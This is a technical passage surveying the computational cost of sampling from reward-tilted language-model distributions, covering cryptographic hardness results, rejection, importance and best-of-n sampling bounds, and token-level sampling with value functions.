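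An approximate model doesn't escape this. Arnon and colleagues consider models of polynomial size that write from left to right and have no memory except the text. If f is secure against polynomial-size circuits, they prove, the KL divergence from the true distribution of (f(s), s) to any such model exceeds ln n nats. To see why, give the model f(x) for a random x as its opening and test whether the n bits it writes next are a preimage. The true distribution always passes this test. Let p be the probability that the model passes. Applying a test to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so −ln p is at most the divergence, which gives

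p ≥ exp(−KL).

A divergence of ln n or less would mean a success probability of at least 1/n, and one-wayness rules that out. The same argument works for any fixed multiple of ln n.

A model that can insert tokens anywhere can produce the pair (f(s), s) by writing s first and then inserting the bits of f(s) before it. Arnon and colleagues show that this gives the exact distribution. It only helps when the model chooses the seed s itself. If the prompt supplies a value z and the model must find an s with f(s) = z, any efficient procedure for completing the pair inverts f, regardless of the order in which it writes the tokens.

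The hardness result itself requires a cryptographic assumption. Arnon and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Levin showing that if efficient algorithms could invert every efficiently computable function on average, then efficient token-by-token sampling would always be possible. This would include writing f(s) and then a matching seed, but the same inversion algorithms would also break cryptography.

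### Diffusion models and rejection sampling

Researchers proved a similar result for image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. For this it needs the scores of the data distribution, which are the gradients of the log-density after blurring with various amounts of noise. Many applications also supply a measurement, such as a picture with a missing region or the raw data of an MRI scan, and call for a random image consistent with it. If the measurement is z = Ax + noise, where x is the image, A is a known matrix and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the target is the model's density multiplied by

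exp(−‖Ax − z‖² / (2σ²))

and renormalised. This is a reward tilt with reward −‖Ax − z‖²/2 and temperature σ². The usual name for the task is posterior sampling.

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove that if one-way functions exist, there are distributions that a diffusion model samples in polynomial time but for which posterior sampling takes superpolynomial time. The bound applies even to crude samplers that, for 90% of measurements, produce an output within distance 1/10 of a true posterior sample with probability 90%, so the hardness again holds for typical targets.

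The plain pair (s, f(s)) is not enough for their proof. At intermediate amounts of blur, many different pairs contribute to the score at a given point, so the scores themselves might be hard to compute. The difficulty could then lie in building the diffusion model rather than conditioning it. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by encoding each bit of f(s) in a coordinate that follows a bell curve but takes only values on a grid with spacing ε. One value of the bit shifts the grid by ε/2. Heavy blur removes the difference between the two grids, so all coordinates become nearly independent and the scores are simple. Under light blur, the other coordinates still reveal s, so a network can compute f(s) and then the score. A network of polynomial size handles both cases. Measuring the grid coordinates with noise well below ε reveals z, and rounding the other coordinates of a posterior sample gives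 a preimage.

They also claim that rejection sampling, which here draws images without regard to the measurement and accepts each with a probability equal to the exponential factor above, is essentially optimal. The claim needs the stronger assumption that some one-way function on m bits takes time exponential in m to invert. Under this assumption, posterior sampling with m measurements takes at least 2^(cm) steps for some constant c > 0. On the same instances, rejection sampling takes 2^(O(m log log d)) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the dimension d. The two bounds match except for the log log d factor and the constants in the exponent, but those constants can matter a great deal. For m = 100, 2^(0.1m) is about a thousand and 2^m is about 10^30. The theorem therefore rules out a general subexponential algorithm, but not one that is much faster than rejection sampling at realistic sizes.

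For language models the plain pair is enough, because an autoregressive model needs only next-token probabilities, not blurred scores. Under the stronger assumption, with seeds of n bits, every sampler needs exponential time on random targets. Rejection sampling from the base model gives an upper bound that is also exponential in n. A target that the base model produces with probability p takes 1/p draws on average and is chosen with the same probability p, so it contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average over targets. That average therefore equals the number of distinct outputs of f, which is at most 2^n.

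Gupta and colleagues also remark that many candidate one-way functions have constant-depth circuits, and this applies here too. Each bit of f(s) can then depend on a small fixed number of seed bits. A base model with only a few layers could plausibly write such a pair, so the hardness doesn't depend on a long computation inside the model.

### What training can store

For a single target, training can do the hard computation in advance. Suppose f is one-to-one. A developer who finds the preimage of z can store it in the parameters, and the model then samples π* exactly by outputting it. The same works for a thousand targets. But with 256-bit seeds there are about 10^77 possible targets, too many to store in any table, so training would have to find a compact shortcut that inverts f in general.

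Cryptographers usually assume that no such shortcut exists. Security against polynomial-size circuits covers attackers who compute for unlimited time beforehand, as long as the stored result has polynomial size and the attack itself runs in polynomial time. A trained model that receives z in its prompt fits this description. Under this assumption, no amount of training produces a polynomial-size model that samples from π* for more than a negligible fraction of random targets.

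Other limits on training follow from weaker assumptions, but they concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues rules out an exact match to π* by any efficient autoregressive model when the valid responses are problems followed by correct solutions. The proof uses only which responses have positive probability, so it also rules out a model that merely has the same support, meaning the same set of possible responses. A response in their construction consists of a formula, a separator and an assignment, for example

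(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃) # 110.

This one is valid, but the same formula followed by 010 is not, because 010 makes the first clause false.

Ordinary fine-tuning already fails to match the support because a softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. Every response that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible, so the theorem matters mainly for models that can also rule tokens out, for instance by masking. Kim and colleagues conclude that a strict guarantee needs a check at inference time, and they propose training a model to approximate π* and then discarding its invalid responses.

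Their theorem applies to a single program that handles responses of every length. It leaves open whether a series of ever larger models, each trained for longer responses, could succeed. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) rule this out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They allow a separate set of parameters for each length and require only that its size grow polynomially. The parameters may come from unlimited data and computation, or even from an oracle that answers questions no computer can answer. The result assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time programs can answer with the help of such parameters. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the existence of one-way functions secure against polynomial-size circuits.

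The example that Lin and colleagues give is a tilt, although they don't describe it as one. A string is valid if it consists of a formula followed by a satisfying assignment, and each valid string of length ℓ gets the weight (1/3)^(ℓ+1). This weight is the string's probability under a base model that at each step writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3. The validity check is the hard constraint.

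If a formula has no solution, no valid string begins with it, so the next-token probabilities after it are undefined. The proof avoids this problem by converting each formula φ into a formula φ′ with one extra variable. The all-zeros assignment satisfies φ′, and so does a 1 followed by any solution of φ. The probability that the next bit after φ′ is 1 is therefore always defined, and it is positive exactly when φ has a solution. A model that computes this probability therefore decides whether φ is satisfiable.

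Lin and colleagues also rule out models that approximate every nonzero next-token probability to within a constant factor, even when the computation is randomised and may fail up to a third of the time. A version of this result holds when every string has positive probability, so the hardness isn't only about telling zero from nonzero. They prove that if an efficient autoregressive model gives positive probability to every valid string in their example, it ranks some invalid string at least as high as some valid one.

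These theorems require accuracy after every relevant prefix, including prefixes that almost never occur. In the example of Lin and colleagues, the base model writes 50 or more bits with probability (2/3)^50, about 1.6 × 10^-9, and conditioning multiplies this probability by at most the constant 1/Z. A large enough finite table of short strings therefore comes within any fixed total variation distance of π*. Proving a limit on how closely a trained model can match π* on likely responses requires a measure of average error.

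### Pseudoentropy as a test of what a model can learn

Arnon and colleagues (2026) give such a measure. They represent an autoregressive model as a sequential sampler, with one circuit per position. Each circuit takes the text so far and fresh random bits as input and outputs a token. The circuits may depend on the target distribution in any way, as long as their size is polynomial. They only have to sample the next token, whereas the models of Lin and colleagues must compute its probability. The limits therefore apply to a broader class of models.

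The criterion compares two kinds of unpredictability. The entropy of a distribution is the mean of −log₂ of the probability of a draw, in bits, and it measures how unpredictable the draw is to someone with unlimited computing power. Next-block pseudoentropy measures how unpredictable the tokens look to an efficient observer who sees everything before them. More exactly, draw a response y of H tokens from the target and choose a position at random. The target has next-block pseudoentropy at least k if there is a substitute for the token at that position with two properties:

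- Given the true prefix, no circuit of a given size can tell the substitute from the true token, except with a small advantage.
- The entropy of the substitute given the prefix is at least k/H on average over positions.

The pseudoentropy gap is the largest such k minus the true entropy of the response. The gap is very large for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the generator stretches 256 bits to a million, the output has at most 256 bits of true entropy but passes every efficient test as a million coin flips, so the gap is at least 999,744 bits. For the pair (f(s), s), Arnon and colleagues derive a gap of at least ½ log₂ n bits.

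Arnon and colleagues show that a distribution has a small next-block pseudoentropy gap if and only if an efficient sequential sampler with no private memory can sample it with small KL error. If the gap is δ bits, every sampler below a certain size has a KL divergence from the target of nearly δ bits or more. If the gap is slightly below δ, some sampler has an error of at most δ, and its size is polynomial in H, the vocabulary size, the size of the observer's circuits and the inverse of the accuracy. They credit the idea to Vadhan and Zheng (2012) and Agrawal and colleagues (2019), and supply a formal, quantitative proof.

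The equivalence does not depend on any unproven assumption. The assumption that one-way functions secure against polynomial-size circuits exist is used only to prove that a particular distribution, such as (f(s), s), has a large gap.

The gap for π* limits every polynomial-size model that generates text from left to right, whatever its architecture, data or training method. More training can't remove the error if the gap is large. A small gap means that suitable parameters exist, though training may fail to find them. For a model that must handle many prompts, the relevant gap is an average over prompts, with the prompt visible to the observer, because the model could simply store the answer to a single fixed prompt.

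Private memory may help a sampler if there is enough of it. Arnon and colleagues prove that a memoryless sampler can imitate one with k bits of private state if its circuits grow by a factor of roughly 2^k. Hidden bits therefore don't help if their number grows only logarithmically with the length, but a few hundred might. Lin and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about hidden tokens, which a model writes and later deletes. A model that first writes a hidden assignment can then write a formula that the assignment satisfies, and so produce only satisfiable formulas. Hidden tokens add no power if they come after all the visible ones.

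A hidden scratchpad of this kind lets a model write (f(s), s) easily, since it can draw s there before writing any output. The scratchpad doesn't help the model sample from the tilted distribution π* when the prompt contains z. A model with a scratchpad of polynomial length is still an efficient algorithm, and sampling from π* would still invert f.

### How common such instances are

These constructions draw their targets at random but use a deliberately chosen function. The proofs show that some combinations of base model and reward are hard, but they do not estimate how often natural prompts and rewards produce a hard combination. Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether most efficiently checkable constraints are out of reach for autoregressive models. They connect the question to the average-case complexity of NP-complete problems, where most questions remain open. Gupta and colleagues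 describe their hard distribution as not very "nice". They note that people run approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results, and they suggest looking for properties of the data that would explain this.

Some evidence suggests that sampling can be easier under ordinary constraints. Kim and colleagues tested two constraints that their base models rarely satisfied. One required a text to contain a specified string, and the other required a story with a negative opening to end positively. For each, they trained an autoregressive approximation to π* and discarded its invalid outputs, which raised the acceptance rate well above the base model's and kept the output distribution close to the target. Two constraints are a small sample, and neither resembles a request for a working program or a correct proof, where the reward checks the result of a long computation.

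For other rewards the evidence is harder to get. A trained model with a small KL divergence from π* shows that the pseudoentropy gap is small, but a training run that ends with a large divergence doesn't show that the gap is large, because the run may have missed good parameters. Showing that a natural reward produces a large gap would require a hardness assumption about that reward, like those cryptographers have tested for decades about functions such as multiplication.

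## How the cost grows with the KL divergence from the base model

Hardness proofs show that some tilts have no efficient sampler, but they don't establish how much computation a particular tilt requires. If an algorithm treats the base model and the reward as black boxes, we can measure its computation by counting its queries to them. For the simplest algorithms, the number of queries depends largely on KL(π* || π_ref), the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model.

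The relation is simplest for a hard constraint. If a response from the base model satisfies the constraint with probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p). Rejection sampling draws complete responses until one satisfies the constraint, and that response is an exact sample from π*. This takes 1/p draws on average, which equals exp(KL), so every extra 2.3 nats multiplies the expected number of draws by about ten. Each draw requires H calls to the base model, one per token.

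The match is exact because the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals 1/p for every permitted response. Under a soft tilt, the ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which varies with the reward. The KL divergence is the mean of its logarithm under π*, so it gives a typical value, but some responses may have much larger ratios. How much those responses matter depends on what the algorithm has to produce.

### One hundred weighted bits

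In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the ratio varies but every quantity is easy to compute. The base model generates H independent fair bits, and the tilt is exp(number of ones), which is equivalent to setting the reward to the fraction of ones and β = 1/H. The tilt is a product with a factor of e for each one and 1 for each zero, so the tilted bits are also independent, and each is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.731.

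When H = 100, a typical response has 50 ones under the base model and 73 under π*. The normalising constant is ((1 + e)/2)^100, or about e^62.0, so the log-ratio of a response is its number of ones minus 62.0. Under π*, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 4.4 and a mean of 11.1. This mean is the KL divergence in nats, so exp(KL) is about 66,000.

Exact rejection sampling needs far more draws than that. For a soft tilt, it draws responses y from the base model and accepts each with probability τ(y)/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest tilt of any response, repeating until it accepts one. The average number of draws is τ_max/Z. This equals the sequence-level coverage, which is the largest ratio of tilted to base probability. Here the string of one hundred ones has the largest ratio, about 3 × 10^16.

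Nearly all of this computation is needed only because of strings that π* almost never produces. For example, the all-ones string has a probability of about 2.5 × 10^-14 under π*, but an exact sampler still has to return it 3 × 10^16 times as often as the base model does, which lowers the acceptance probability of every other string.

### Estimating averages under the tilted distribution

Importance sampling estimates an average under π* without producing a sample from it. It draws n responses from the base model, weights each by the ratio of its probability under π* to its probability under the base model, and takes the weighted average of the quantity of interest f. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it needs about exp(KL) draws, where the exponent can shift by roughly the spread of the log-ratio.

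The responses whose log-ratio is close to its mean together have most of the probability under π*. Their total probability under the base model is smaller by a factor of about exp(KL), so the base model produces roughly one of them in every exp(KL) draws. A much smaller sample will probably contain none of them.

The theorem makes this precise. If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, the mean absolute error of the estimate is at most

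‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log-ratio > KL + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under π*, and P is also a probability under π*. If instead n = exp(KL − t), the estimate fails even for the constant function f = 1, whose average is 1. The probability that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log-ratio ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ).

Both bounds become useful once t is several times the standard deviation of the log-ratio. In the 100-bit example, one standard deviation either side of the mean already gives a range from about 800 to about 5.5 million draws. On a log scale, this range narrows relative to the KL divergence as responses get longer, because the divergence grows in proportion to H and the standard deviation only in proportion to √H. Chatterjee and Diaconis leave open what happens inside the range. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026)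 reports a necessary and sufficient condition that closes this gap.

For a language model, Z is usually unknown, so the weights are the tilts divided by their sum over the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for the resulting estimate, which can fail without any visible sign. In the 100-bit example, a response from π* has at most 69 ones with probability 0.21. But about 96% of the time, all of a thousand draws from the base model have at most 69 ones, so the estimate of that probability is exactly 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the observed spread of the weights to judge whether the estimate has converged.

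Another common way to choose n is from the variance of the estimate. For f = 1 the variance is χ²/n, where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the mean of the ratio under π*, minus 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives necessary and sufficient sample sizes from this divergence. In the 100-bit example χ² is about 2.5 × 10^8, nearly four thousand times exp(KL).

The two criteria differ because a very rare draw with a huge weight can account for most of the variance while affecting almost no runs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that, in the extreme case, the mean squared error can be infinite while the mean absolute error is moderate. For a language model with finitely many possible responses, χ² is always finite, but it can still greatly overstate the number of draws a typical run needs.

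### Choosing one response from many

Sampling from π* requires producing a single response whose distribution is approximately π*. Many methods draw N responses from the base model and select one using their rewards and any other available information about them. The most familiar is best-of-N, which returns the response with the highest reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound that applies to every such selection rule, however much computation it uses.

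For a number M, define the excess as

E(M) = Σ max(0, π*(y) − M · π_ref(y)), over all complete responses y.

The excess E(M) is the part of the tilted distribution π* that lies above M times the base distribution. It shrinks as M grows and reaches zero when M equals the sequence-level coverage. By the lower bound, if E(N) is greater than ε, no rule for selecting among N draws comes within total variation distance ε of π*.

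To prove this, let S be the set of responses whose ratio exceeds N. A rule can return a response in S only if at least one of its draws lies in S, which happens with probability at most N · π_ref(S). The target gives S probability π*(S), so the total variation distance is at least π*(S) − N · π_ref(S), which equals E(N).

A rule that selects one of N responses drawn from the base model π_ref returns any given response y with probability at most N · π_ref(y). The KL divergence of its output from the base model is therefore at most ln N, so reaching a divergence of 11.1 nats takes at least 66,000 draws.

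Truncated rejection sampling nearly achieves the lower bound. It uses a threshold M below the sequence-level coverage and accepts each draw with probability min(1, ratio/M). If it rejects all N draws, it returns one of them. Its total variation error is at most the larger of E(M) and the probability that it rejects every draw. With M chosen so that E(M) = ε, about M · ln(1/ε) draws are enough for an error of ε. This is only about ln(1/ε) times the minimum number of draws, though the sampler also needs a good estimate of Z to compute the ratios.

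Computing the excess for the 100-bit example gives these approximate numbers:

| Total variation error | Fewest draws for any selection rule | Draws for truncated rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 × 10^5 | 10^6 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^8 |
| 1% | 6 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 0 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 on average, without a limit on draws |

Even a crude sample takes several times exp(KL) draws from the base model here, because a sampler has to reproduce the upper half of the log-ratio's distribution as well as its centre. But with an allowed error of 1%, truncated rejection sampling needs only about one ten-millionth as many draws as exact rejection sampling.

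### When a small divergence hides a large cost

Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that when only the KL divergence is known, about exp(KL/ε) draws are enough for a total variation error of ε, up to logarithmic factors and a constant in the exponent. The division by ε comes from Markov's inequality. The log-ratio has mean KL under π*, so it exceeds KL/ε with probability at most about ε. Truncating the ratio at exp(KL/ε) therefore loses at most about ε of the tilted probability.

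Some tilts require far more than exp(KL) draws from the base model. Suppose the base model produces a high-reward response with probability 10^-12, and the tilt raises this probability to 10% without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses. The log-ratio of tilted to base probability is about 25.3 for a high-reward response and −0.1 otherwise, so the KL divergence is only 2.4 nats and exp(KL) is about 11. A sampler with a total variation error of at most 5% must return a high-reward response at least 5% of the time. A sampler that selects from N base-model draws returns one with probability at most N × 10^-12, so it needs at least 5 × 10^10 draws.

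The example shows that the KL divergence predicts the number of samples needed well only if the log-ratio is concentrated. It doesn't contradict Chatterjee and Diaconis, because the standard deviation of its log-ratio is 7.6, three times the mean. Block and Polyanskiy also prove that their bound is essentially the best possible based on the KL divergence alone.

Other divergences, such as χ², reflect rare responses with large ratios better than KL does. Up to logarithmic factors, χ²/ε draws are enough. For the jackpot, this is about 2 × 10^11 draws, which is close to the minimum, whereas exp(KL/ε) is about 10^21. But for the 100-bit example at an error of 5%, χ²/ε is about 5 × 10^9, over a hundred times the minimum of 4 × 10^7. The excess gives a tighter estimate of the number of draws than either divergence, but computing it requires the whole distribution of the ratio.

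### Sampling the hundred bits in a hundred steps

All these lower bounds apply to rules that select among complete responses from the base model. An algorithm that builds a response itself can be far more efficient. In the 100-bit example, a sampler that generates the bits independently, making each a one with probability 0.731, produces an exact sample from π* in 100 steps.

This is the next-token rule with the exact value function V*. Here, the value of a prefix with h bits is ((1 + e)/2)^(100−h) times exp(number of ones so far). The token-level coverage, the largest ratio of tilted to base next-token probability, is 0.731/0.5, or about 1.46. The sequence-level coverage is 1.46^100, because the ratios of the hundred bits multiply. Rohatgi and colleagues observe that for sequences of length H, the sequence-level coverage can reach 2^H even when the token-level coverage is at most 2. With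 the exact V*, the number of draws that token-by-token rejection sampling needs is about H times the token-level coverage, up to logarithmic factors.

At H = 1,000, with the same weights, the KL divergence is 111 nats and exp(KL) is about 10^48, but the token-by-token sampler finishes in 1,000 steps. A tilt with a large KL divergence can therefore still be easy to sample from, although it is slow for algorithms that can only draw responses from the base model until a suitable one appears.

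### A secret in the reward

For some tilts, every algorithm needs about exp(KL) steps, even if it can construct its own responses. Suppose the base model writes H fair bits, and a response satisfies the constraint if its first k bits equal a secret string. The algorithm knows everything except the secret. It can test any complete response, but each test reveals only whether all k bits are right, so finding the secret takes about 2^k tests. The normalising constant is 2^-k, so the KL divergence is k ln 2 and exp(KL) = 2^k.

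Suppose the secret is chosen at random and the algorithm's own random choices are fixed in advance. Each test then depends only on the answers to earlier tests, so if every answer is "no", the algorithm tests a fixed list of q responses and then outputs one fixed response. If the secret matches none of these q + 1 responses, the output is invalid. The algorithm therefore succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/2^k. This bound still holds after averaging over the algorithm's random choices, so for at least one secret its probability of success is no higher.

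A sampler with a total variation error below 1/2 returns a valid response more than half the time, so it needs at least 2^(k−1) tests, or exp(KL)/2. This is about half a million for k = 20 and about 6 × 10^17 for k = 60. Testing the possible secrets in random order takes about this many tests on average. Rejection sampling takes 2^k tests because it may test the same secret more than once, but this is within a factor of two of the best possible algorithm.

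Like other query bounds, this one doesn't apply to an algorithm that can read the reward's code and find the secret there. It also fails if the algorithm can test whether a prefix agrees with the secret, because each test reveals one bit and k tests are enough to find it.

Botta and colleagues give a similar comparison for a target that consists of the single string 0^H and a base model that generates independent fair bits. Rejection sampling takes 2^H · H calls to the model on average. Redrawing each bit until a perfect process verifier accepts the prefix takes 2H calls on average. The KL divergence from the base model is H ln 2 for both methods.

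### A secret in the base model

The secret can also be in the base model. In the parity example from Botta and colleagues, the model can produce an even number of ones only after one secret prefix of H − 1 bits. It generates that prefix with probability 2^-(H−1), so the KL divergence is (H − 1) ln 2.

The algorithm may query the next-token distribution at any prefix. At prefixes shorter than H − 1 bits, this distribution is always a fair coin flip, which reveals nothing about the secret. A query at a prefix of exactly H − 1 bits rules out one candidate. Searching these prefixes in random order finds the secret after about 2^(H−2) queries on average. This is the correct lower bound, and it equals about exp(KL)/2, the same as for a secret in the reward. Botta and colleagues state a lower bound of 2^(H−1), which is about twice as large as it should be.

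A yes-or-no process verifier for the constraint doesn't help here. Any prefix of fewer than H bits can be completed to a string with an even number of ones, so the verifier accepts all of them. The exact V* also depends on the base model and is zero as soon as a prefix differs from the secret, so access to V* would let an algorithm find the secret one bit at a time.

Rohatgi and colleagues cite this work and their own Proposition G.5 for the general point that tilted sampling can be intractable without further information, such as a value function.

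In other cases, the cost depends on whether the algorithm can choose which prefixes to query the model at. Rege extends his hidden-path example to the standard fine-tuning objective J, whose optimum is π*. Only one response earns a reward. It consists of D known tokens, then L hidden tokens, then one of two possible tokens. As before, the base model slightly favours the correct token while the response stays on the path, but is uniform over the last token. Rege sets the reward high enough that the rewarded response has a tilted probability of about 80%.

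An algorithm that can query chosen prefixes first follows the known tokens. It then finds each hidden token by sampling repeatedly at the current prefix and taking the most common result. This leaves two candidates for the rewarded response, and the algorithm can identify the right one with one reward query. It then has both the base model and the reward, so it can specify π* exactly.

An algorithm that must start every query at the prompt learns about the hidden tokens only when a random response follows all D known tokens. It can also guess complete responses and query their rewards, but there are too many candidates for this to help much. With two tokens in the vocabulary, a probability of 2/3 for the favoured token, D = 50 and L = 49, the KL divergence is about 32 nats. Rege's bounds then give:

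- with chosen prefixes, 4,510 next-token samples and one reward query are enough to find π* exactly with probability 2/3;
- without them, an algorithm that makes a thousand reward queries needs more than 400 million responses to come within β/4 of the maximum of J with the same probability.

The two cases have the same base model, reward and KL divergence, so anyone claiming that sampling takes exp(KL) computation has to specify what the algorithm may query.

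### Bounded rewards

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, every tilt lies between 1 and exp(R/β). Z is then at least 1, so the sequence-level coverage is at most exp(R/β). Rejection sampling can accept a draw y with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), without knowing Z or the highest reward that actually occurs. It needs at most exp(R/β) draws on average, for any base model and response length.

The limit on the number of draws is small for mild tilts, but halving the temperature β squares it. It is about 3 when R/β = 1, about 150 when R/β = 5, about 22,000 when R/β = 10, and about 5 × 10^8 when R/β = 20.

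The secret-bits example shows that no general bound based on R/β can be much better. In this example, a response earns reward R if it matches the k secret bits and 0 otherwise, with R/β = k ln 2. Matching responses then have slightly more than half of the tilted probability. A sampler with a total variation error of 1/4 must produce a matching response more than a quarter of the time, so it needs about 2^k/4 reward queries, or exp(R/β)/4. The KL divergence of this tilt is only about (k/2) ln 2 − ln 2, so the number of queries needed is about exp(2 · KL). This exceeds exp(KL) because the log-ratio takes two very different values, as in the jackpot example.

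For many rewards the bound is much too high. In the 100-bit example, R/β = 100, so the bound is about 3 × 10^43 draws, while the sequence-level coverage is 3 × 10^16.

### Soft best-of-n

Rejection sampling has no fixed budget, because it continues until it accepts a draw. A developer may prefer to draw n responses, perhaps in parallel, and return one of them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a method that selects draw y_i with probability

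exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ exp(r(y_j)/β), with the sum over all n draws.

With one draw, the output follows the base model's distribution, and as the number of draws n grows, its distribution approaches π*. If β tends to zero with n fixed, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

If π̂ is the output distribution for n draws, the paper proves that

KL(π* || π̂) ≤ ln(1 + χ²/n),

where χ² is again the chi-squared divergence of π* from the base model. (The paper writes it as the squared coefficient of variation of the tilt, which is the same number.) For the 100-bit example, a billion draws give a bound of about 0.23 nats. Reducing the bound to 0.005 nats, which guarantees a total variation error of at most 5%, takes about 5 × 10^10 draws.

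The constant depends strongly on the temperature β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/n, which is close to exp(1/β)/(4n) at low temperatures. The numerator is about 0.27 at β = 1, about 5,500 at β = 0.1 and about 1.2 × 10^8 at β = 0.05. Taking n draws guarantees a divergence of at most ε if β is at least 1/ln(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.01, this guarantee holds down to a temperature of 0.27 for a thousand draws and only down to 0.094 for a million.

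The paper also claims that the O(1/n) rate for the divergence is the best possible, because the total variation error falls no faster than 1/√n. An example contradicts this. Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability, and the tilt of one is three times that of the other. The target probability of the better response is then 0.75. Soft best-of-n returns it with probability 0.694 for n = 4 and 0.724 for n = 8. Doubling n therefore reduces the error by more than half, from 0.056 to 0.026, while an error proportional to 1/√n would fall by only 29%.

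For large n, a second-order expansion gives an error of about 0.19/n in this example. The same kind of expansion applies to any fixed base model and reward, so the total variation error eventually falls as 1/n and the KL divergence as 1/n². The upper bounds still hold, but they understate how quickly the method converges when n is large.

### ExpBoN

*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) proposes a selection rule with exponentially fast convergence. The rule draws n responses, adds independent noise to each r(y)/β, and returns the response with the highest total. Each noise term follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds any a ≥ 0 with probability e^-a.

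The method works because it contains an exact rejection sampler. The total for a draw y reaches r_max/β, where r_max is the highest reward of any response, with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). This equals τ(y)/τ_max, the acceptance probability in exact rejection sampling. Because exponential noise is memoryless, the amount by which a draw exceeds this level has the same distribution whatever its reward. The draws that reach the level are therefore equally likely to have the highest total, and the one that does is an exact sample from π*. If no draw reaches the level, the method still returns the one with the highest total. Unlike the rejection sampler, it doesn't require the value of r_max.

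Each draw reaches the level with probability 1/C on average, where C is the sequence-level coverage. Liu and colleagues show that the output distribution after n draws is a mixture of π* and another distribution, which has weight (1 − 1/C)^n. The total variation error is at most this weight, which is close to exp(−n/C) for large C.

Liu and colleagues compare the two methods on a toy problem with three responses, where C is only 3.9. With ten draws, KL(π* || π̂) is 0.00036 nats for ExpBoN and 0.0062 for soft best-of-n. They also prove that, for any set of draws, ExpBoN's expected reward is at least as high as soft best-of-n's.

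The guarantee is much less useful when C is large, because the exponential decay becomes noticeable only after about C draws. In the 100-bit example, a billion draws reach the top level with a probability of only 3 × 10^-8, so the upper bound on the total variation error is almost 1, although the actual error may be much smaller. The bound for soft best-of-n is informative with a billion draws because it depends on χ², which is 2.5 × 10^8, instead of C, which is 3 × 10^16.

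As the temperature β falls toward zero, C rises toward a limit of 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of producing a response with the highest reward. Near that limit, ExpBoN needs about ln(1/ε)/p draws for an error of ε. If p is 1/1,000, an error of 1% takes about 4,600 draws.

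## Token-by-token sampling with a value function, and how its errors accumulate

Best-of-n and ordinary rejection sampling evaluate only complete responses, so they may discard a hundred good tokens because of one bad one. An algorithm with access to the value function can reject the bad token immediately. This works well as long as the values are accurate.

### Rejection sampling one token at a time

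Token-level rejection sampling builds a response from left to right. At a prefix s, let M be the largest value V*(sa) that any next token a can produce. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a token a from the base model's next-token distribution at s.
2. Accept it with probability V*(sa)/M.
3. After an acceptance, append the token and move to the next position. After a rejection, draw again at s.

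A single draw produces and accepts token a with probability π_ref(a | s) · V*(sa)/M. Since M is the same for every token, the accepted tokens follow the next-token rule, so H accepted tokens make an exact sample from π*.

The mean of V*(sa) under the base model is V*(s), so a draw succeeds with probability V*(s)/M, and each position takes M/V*(s) draws on average. By the next-token rule, M/V*(s) is the largest ratio of tilted to base probability for any token at s, which never exceeds the token-level coverage. The expected number of draws for a complete response is therefore at most H times that coverage.

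The calls to the base model at each position add up over a response, whereas the ratios at each position multiply to give the sequence-level coverage. In the all-zeros example of Botta and colleagues, the ratio is 2 at every position, so a 20-bit response takes 40 calls on average, compared with about 21 million for rejection sampling.

M is usually unknown. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version of the algorithm that estimates V*(s) from a batch of draws and uses the estimate to set the acceptance probability. It needs an upper bound on the token-level coverage and has a small chance of failure. For 100 tokens, a token-level coverage of 2 and a total variation error of 1%, their guarantee limits it to about 68,000 token draws, while exact rejection sampling could need about 10^30 complete responses. If the vocabulary is small, the algorithm can avoid rejection by computing the value of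 every candidate token and sampling from the resulting probabilities. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this would take 150,000 calls to the value function per position.

### What a yes-or-no verifier can do

In the all-zeros example, Botta and colleagues use a perfect yes-or-no process verifier, which is a weaker tool than V*. It does as well as V* there because only one token is permitted at each position. For other constraints, the verifier still guarantees a valid response, since every prefix it accepts has a valid completion. An algorithm that tests every token at every position finds a valid response with at most H verifier calls per vocabulary entry.

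But, as with masking, the valid responses can come out in the wrong proportions. Let m_h be the total base probability of the tokens that the verifier permits at position h of a response y. Redrawing until the verifier accepts divides the base probability by m_h at each position, so the sampler outputs y with probability

π_ref(y) / (m_1 · m_2 · … · m_H).

The target instead divides π_ref(y) by the same number Z for every valid response, so the sampler favours responses that pass through positions with few permitted tokens. In the five-bit grammar of Özgü and colleagues, the last four bits of 00000 are forced. The sampler's divisors at those positions multiply to 1/16, which raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2.

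A perfect verifier can also be hard to compute. If the constraint is a Boolean formula, the verifier's output at the empty prefix shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Fitting the value function to samples

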